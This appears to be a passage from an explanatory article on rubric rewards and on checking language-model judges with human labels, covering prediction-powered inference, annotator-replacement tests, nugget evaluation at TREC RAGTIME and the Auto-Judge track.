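Much of the recent work splits the reward into written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rewards that combine several criteria for each request, with a weight for each. If cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight, a simple version is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The rubric gives 3 points for naming a suitable acid, 2 for saying to rinse the kettle afterwards and 1 for giving a soaking time. An answer that names vinegar and gives a soaking time but leaves out the rinsing gets 4 of the 6 points, or 0.67.

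A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check against a known answer provides the same kind of reward that developers already use for mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that such rewards depend on a verifiable answer, and that developers use rubrics for tasks without one, including some that involve images.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes several ways of using rubrics. One system takes criteria for open-ended questions from web pages. Another uses rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer. The survey also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

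A rubric limits how much the labeller's general tastes affect the score. In the chickpea example, the closing sentence would score nothing unless a criterion covered it. But those tastes could still affect the score through a vague criterion such as "is friendly and clear", and model judges can also be too lenient with their own output on yes-or-no criteria. A rubric also gives no credit for anything its writer left out. In the kettle example, a warning to unplug the kettle gets no points, so the reward doesn't help preserve it during training. A higher rubric score is therefore good evidence that answers meet the criteria, but people still have to check whether meeting them makes the answers more helpful.

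### Mixing human and model labels

Developers can use model labels for one criterion and human labels for another, as *Constitutional AI* did for harm and helpfulness, or combine both kinds of labels for the same task. Lee and colleagues combined them to train a summarization model. Human raters preferred its summaries to the starting model's in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

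This is weak evidence against mixing. OpenAI's set already contained about 92,000 human comparisons, so more labels may have added little, whether they came from people or a model. A developer with only a thousand human comparisons might gain much more from adding a model's. Pooling also treated the two kinds of label alike, without, for example, using the human labels to find and correct the model's systematic biases.

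It is hard to tell how much the large laboratories now rely on either kind of label. Anthropic, Google and Meta all experimented with AI feedback between 2022 and 2024, but those experiments don't show how the companies train their current products. Li and colleagues point out that most developers keep their training data secret. This secrecy also makes leakage hard to rule out, because someone choosing a judge for a new model usually can't find out which models helped train the new one.

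## How can a few human judgments check many model judgments?

People can label a random sample of the items that a model has labelled, measure the model's average error on the sample, and subtract it from the model's overall result. The corrected figure is right on average even if the model judges badly. However, a bad judge saves little human work, and even a decent one saves at most half of it when the system being scored is as accurate as the judge. Other safeguards, such as panels of models, need fewer human labels, but people still need some to check whether the safeguards have worked.

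### Subtracting the model's average error

Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. The formula is

estimate = mean of the model's labels on all items + mean of (human label − model label) on the items that people also judged

Suppose a model labels 10,000 passages and calls 60% of them relevant. People then judge 400 of these passages, drawn at random:

| | People say relevant | People say not relevant | Total |
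|---|---|---|---|
| Model says relevant | 192 | 52 | 244 |
| Model says not relevant | 8 | 148 | 156 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The model labelled 60% of the 10,000 passages relevant. On the 400 passages that people also judged, the model labelled 61% relevant and people labelled 50% relevant, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 60 + (50 − 61) = 49%.

The human labels alone would have given 50%, which is almost the same. The benefit of adding the model's labels is a smaller standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

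standard error = √[variance of (human − model)/n + variance of model/N]

Here n is 400 and N is 10,000. Of the 400 passages, 2% are labeled relevant only by people and 13% only by the model, so they disagree on 15%, and the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.11² = 0.138. The variance of the model's labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 680 passages to reach a standard error of 1.9 points.

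The formula subtracts any consistent bias in the model's labels, but frequent disagreement between the model and people makes the estimate noisier. In this example, the benefit of using the model's labels disappears once the two disagree on about a quarter of the passages, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5. Many model judges have had a lower kappa with assessors on single passages. One can also multiply the model's labels by a weight, such as one half, in both parts of the formula. The estimate is still right on average, and a low weight limits the noise that a poor judge adds.

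### Sampling from the systems under test

The correction assumes that people judged a random sample of the items the model labelled. It also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't remove the assessors' mistakes. Passages for the same query tend to share labelling errors, so in search evaluation, sampling whole queries is safer than sampling single passages.

The most important requirement is that the human-judged sample come from the systems now being tested. Suppose a developer measures the 11-point error on an old search engine and reuses it for a new one. The new engine ranks with a model similar to the judge, and the judge calls 95% of its results relevant when people would accept 70%. Subtracting the old 11 points gives 84%, which is still 14 points too high, and the standard error does not reflect this error.

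With 400 fresh human labels on the new engine's results, the estimate would be about 70%, the correct value. But if the judge accepts everything that people accept, plus the extra 25%, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.3 for the human labels alone. So when the judge and the system resemble each other, the correction still gives the right estimate, but the judge's labels barely make it more precise.

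Another way to correct the result is to estimate how often the judge accepts relevant and irrelevant passages. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into the estimate. In the table above, the model accepts 192 of 200 relevant passages (96%) and 52 of 200 irrelevant ones (26%). In the simplest version of the idea,

share relevant = (share the model accepts − 0.26) / (0.96 − 0.26)

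If the judge accepts 60%, this gives 48.6%, close to the earlier estimate. The two methods differ when a new system is better. If 80% of its passages are relevant and the judge's two rates stay the same, the judge accepts 82%. Subtracting the old 11 points gives 71%, while the formula that uses the rates gives the correct 80%. But the rates can change too, especially when a system selects the kind of irrelevant passage the judge tends to accept, so fresh labels are still safer.

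### Corrected scores for search engines

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, applied the correction to search scores, using each query's DCG@10 (the unnormalised form of nDCG) instead of each passage's label. They scored BM25, a word-matching formula, with the open model FLAN-UL2 as the judge. On queries from the Deep Learning track, BM25 averaged 8.25 with the assessors' labels and 12.93 with the model's, a large error to correct.

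They computed 95% confidence intervals and checked how often the intervals contained the true score over 500 repetitions. The corrected intervals reached the 95% target with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries on the Deep Learning data and fewer than 40 on the 2004 Robust data. The usual method, which resamples only the human-labelled queries, needed at least 40 on the Deep Learning data and fell slightly short of the target with 100 on the Robust data.

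However, the corrected intervals were wider than the usual ones on the Deep Learning data and about equally wide on the Robust data. The correction therefore mainly made the intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, with little or no gain in precision. When the researchers made the model's labels artificially more accurate, the corrected intervals became clearly narrower than the usual ones. FLAN-UL2 was not the strongest model even at the time, and the researchers had not tuned its prompt, so a current model might do better.

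They also tested conformal risk control, which gives each passage an optimistic and a pessimistic relevance value and uses the human-labelled queries to set how far apart the two must be. It produced the narrowest intervals, with fewer than 30 labelled queries on one collection and fewer than 50 on the other. It can also give an interval for a single query, which prediction-powered inference can't do.

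The correction can be used for more than rankings. *ARES* (2023) applied it to systems that retrieve text and write an answer from it, to estimate how often the retrieved text is relevant and how often the answer is faithful to that text.

### How much labelling a correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can more than halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

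To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. In the best case for the correction, the judge rejects all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and another 10% that are right, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The variance of the human labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance of the difference between human and judge labels is also 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The plain formula therefore saves no human labels, even with unlimited model labels. Giving the judge's labels a weight of one half reduces the variance to 0.05, so about 560 human labels give the same precision as 1,000 used alone.

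When a judge is 90% accurate and the model it checks is wrong on 10% of questions, the judge's errors are as common as the ones it has to find. The same judge would be more useful for a weaker model that is wrong on 40% of questions, because most of the judge's rejections could then be right. The limit therefore matters most to developers testing a new model that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply directly to nDCG, which scores a ranking instead of counting right and wrong answers, but it resembles Soboroff's objection that a model which writes the answer key can't properly measure systems better than itself.

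Detecting small differences between systems also still takes many human judgments. If two systems' scores come from separate samples and each has a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so a lead of less than about five points could be due to chance.

### May the model replace an annotator?

Sometimes a researcher wants to use the model's labels without correcting them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding when this is justified. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

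1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the model or the missing annotator is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the annotator does at least as well as the model, and subtract the share on which the model does at least as well as the annotator.
4. Use a t-test to check whether this difference is significantly below an allowance ε, which reflects the higher cost of human labels.
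5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is generous: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model is closer than the missing expert on 15 of 100 items, the expert is closer on 25, and they tie on 60. The expert leads by 10 points, yet the model only narrowly fails (t = −1.6). With 200 items and the same proportions for all three experts, it would pass. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than being as good as an expert.

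Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten sets of human annotations. With a plain prompt, most models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on *SummEval* or MT-Bench's chatbot answers. With four labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on *SummEval*. Ensembles of models did no better than single models with examples.

The MT-Bench comparison was noisy because each item in this test had only about two annotators, which usually left one person to compare the model with. A model can fail the test because it is worse than human annotators, or only because there is too little data to show that it is good enough. The MT-Bench result therefore may not conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

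On *SummEval*, the test favored the model whose scores correlated less with the experts' scores. Mistral, a small model, had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet it matched or beat a random expert on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The test measures how close the scores are, and most *SummEval* scores are high, so a judge that gives nearly everything a high score can do well without telling good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to this imbalance and offer a variant of the test for such data.

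The original test is designed for data in which the same people annotate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is about as high as within the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real cases. Neither test works on an ordinary TREC collection, where each passage has one assessor, so the organisers would have to pay a second and third assessor to judge a sample.

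### Human-written nuggets

People can also write down what a good answer must contain and leave the checking to a model, as in RAGTIME, the TREC 2025 track on multilingual news reports. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues describe the process in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*. Assessors read the documents, collected the important facts and turned them into "nuggets", which are questions with answers, about 16 for each request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then checked which nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported it. Assessors also did these checks by hand for reports of up to 2,000 characters, but doing so for the reports of up to 10,000 characters would have cost too much.

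Tau between the model's and the assessors' rankings of systems on the short reports was only 0.55 for nugget coverage, which means they ordered more than one pair of systems in five differently. For citation support it was 0.66. The model was also much more lenient than the assessors. It gave the organisers' baseline system a coverage of 0.50, while the assessors gave it 0.23. Another system ranked fourth of 46 on the model's coverage scores and 37th on the assessors'. A nugget counts only if the citation supports the sentence, and the model judged 65% of that system's sentences to be supported, while the assessors judged only 27% to be.

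Human-written nuggets therefore keep circularity out of the list of requirements, but not out of the decisions about whether a report meets them. A developer could correct for errors in those decisions by having people check a random sample, as with relevance labels.

The human scores in this comparison include some model judgments. Because of a mistake in assigning the work, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence-citation pairs, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. Treating all the pairs without human judgments as unsupported hardly changed the ranking for coverage, but treating them all as supported lowered tau with the published ranking to 0.82.

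The nuggets also have to be hard to guess. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues suggest testing this by having a model predict the nuggets, replacing the real ones with the predictions, and checking whether the ranking of systems changes. If it hardly changes, a system could prepare for the test without seeing it, and having humans write the nuggets offers little protection.

### Unrelated judges and panels

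An easier precaution is to judge with a model that played no part in the system being judged. Dietz and colleagues describe an AI coaching company, Valence, that uses separate models to write and score conversations, and calibrates the scores against human labels. A company can do this because it knows its own system, but TREC organisers don't control which models participants use. Models from different companies can also learn the same errors from similar text.

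A panel can reduce the errors that its members don't share. Suppose five judges are each right on 80% of passages. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 94%. But if all five make the same mistake on 15% of passages, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is right on only 85%. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the majority's accuracy above 85%.

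For scores that the panel averages, the corresponding formula is

number of independent judges the panel is worth = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than 1.7.

A sample of human labels shows how often two model judges are wrong on the same passages. For example, two judges might each be wrong on 20% of 400 labeled passages. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 16 passages. If both are actually wrong on 60, the second judge adds little information beyond the first.

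Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system under test. This removes the most obvious favouritism, but it also means that different panels score different systems. Prediction-powered inference can use the panel's verdict like any other model label, and the panel's remaining errors then show up in the human sample.

### Reviewing the uncertain cases

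Human time seems best spent checking the judgments the model is least certain about, but this works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and often it isn't. Yu and colleagues found that a small Gemma model was as confident when it wrongly accepted a passage as when it was right.

People who review only the judgments a model is unsure about can miss many errors, even if the model is wrong more often in those cases. Suppose a model is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 passages and gets 40% of those wrong, but only 10% of the other 8,000. Each group contains 800 errors, so people who review all the unsure cases will find half of the errors.

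Reviewing only the unsure cases also leaves the error rate of the rest unknown. Sampling both groups at random, and weighting each result by the group's size, gives the overall error. If the unsure group is 20% of the passages, and the model's labels are 30 points too high in that group and 6 points too high in the other, the overall error is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8 points. A simple average of 200 passages from each group would give 18 points and lead to overcorrection.

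Reviewers who can see the model's label may just accept it, as seems to have happened when assessors edited UMBRELA's grades at TREC 2024. Dietz and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and propose planting wrong labels to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers correct 30 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss at least a quarter of the model's own errors, which tend to be more plausible than labels flipped at random and so harder to catch. Hiding the model's label avoids the problem, and prediction-powered inference works with labels collected that way.

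### Safeguards that developers can copy

Developers can build any automatic safeguard into their systems, so a panel or a list of nuggets can fail for the same reason a single judge can. A panel that is hard to imitate may stay accurate for a year or two, but only human labels collected after the systems are final can show when it stops working.

Dietz and colleagues propose similar guidelines. They accept model judgments in a research paper if the researchers meet three conditions. The researchers must have recently validated the judge against real users' judgments and must also use other measures. They must show that they have dealt with the risk of the judge influencing the system's development. They must also measure and counter the judge's known biases. Dietz and colleagues add that researchers have to repeat the validation because providers can change or withdraw a model without notice.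 They also say that a trusted body should keep some test queries secret.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers can vouch for their own system but usually can't find out what went into the commercial models it uses or into competing systems. Requiring a fresh sample of human judgments for every system compared is more practical, because researchers can then detect the effect on scores without finding its cause.

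### Auto-Judge at TREC

Auto-Judge, a TREC project, tests model judges on new systems. The organisers give people who build model judges the answers that teams have submitted to other TREC tracks, with the teams' names removed. Each judge scores the systems before the official human assessments are public, so it can't have memorised them. The organisers later compare its ranking with the official one.

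The pilot began in late 2025 with 163 runs from three tracks. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, report how some simple judges did. One of them contains no language model. It combines BM25, two measures of shared words and a penalty for answers that are too short or too long. The others use Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They used the UMBRELA prompt for two of the tracks and a similar direct prompt for DRAGUN, whose reports help readers assess whether a news article is credible. The table shows tau with the official rankings:

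| Judge | DRAGUN | Retrieval-augmented generation | RAGTIME, nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

These values are far below the roughly 0.9 that model judges typically reach when ranking search runs. On DRAGUN, word counting beat both language models. A judge that does well on search results may therefore do badly on written reports, even with the same prompt. The models were old by 2026, and a single grade from 0 to 3 is a crude way to judge a long report, so the pilot's other entrants had a weak baseline to beat.

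The highest values, for RAGTIME, are the least informative because the official scores in that comparison came from the automatic scorer, which uses a newer Llama model with the human-written nuggets. A tau of 0.69 there measures agreement between two models, one with human help. Farzi and colleagues suggest that Llama did better than Qwen on this track because it belongs to the same family as the scorer's model.

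Auto-Judge became a full track in 2026. According to TREC Auto-Judge, the test data came out on 26 August with runs from two other tracks, and the organisers moved the deadline for judges from 30 September to 14 October. The manual assessments come after the TREC conference, which NIST's *Call for Participation* schedules for 16 to 20 November, so the judges can't be scored before then.

In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues propose combining several measures, including agreement on the top systems and on single answers, so a judge can't win on overall tau alone. Researchers would use the winning judge until the next round whenever they can't get human assessments. Later rounds would add texts designed to fool the judges, and would have judges work alongside assessors on a limited budget. The winner would be public, so developers could build it into their next systems. Yearly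 rounds are meant to catch this, but they depend on someone paying for new human assessments each time.
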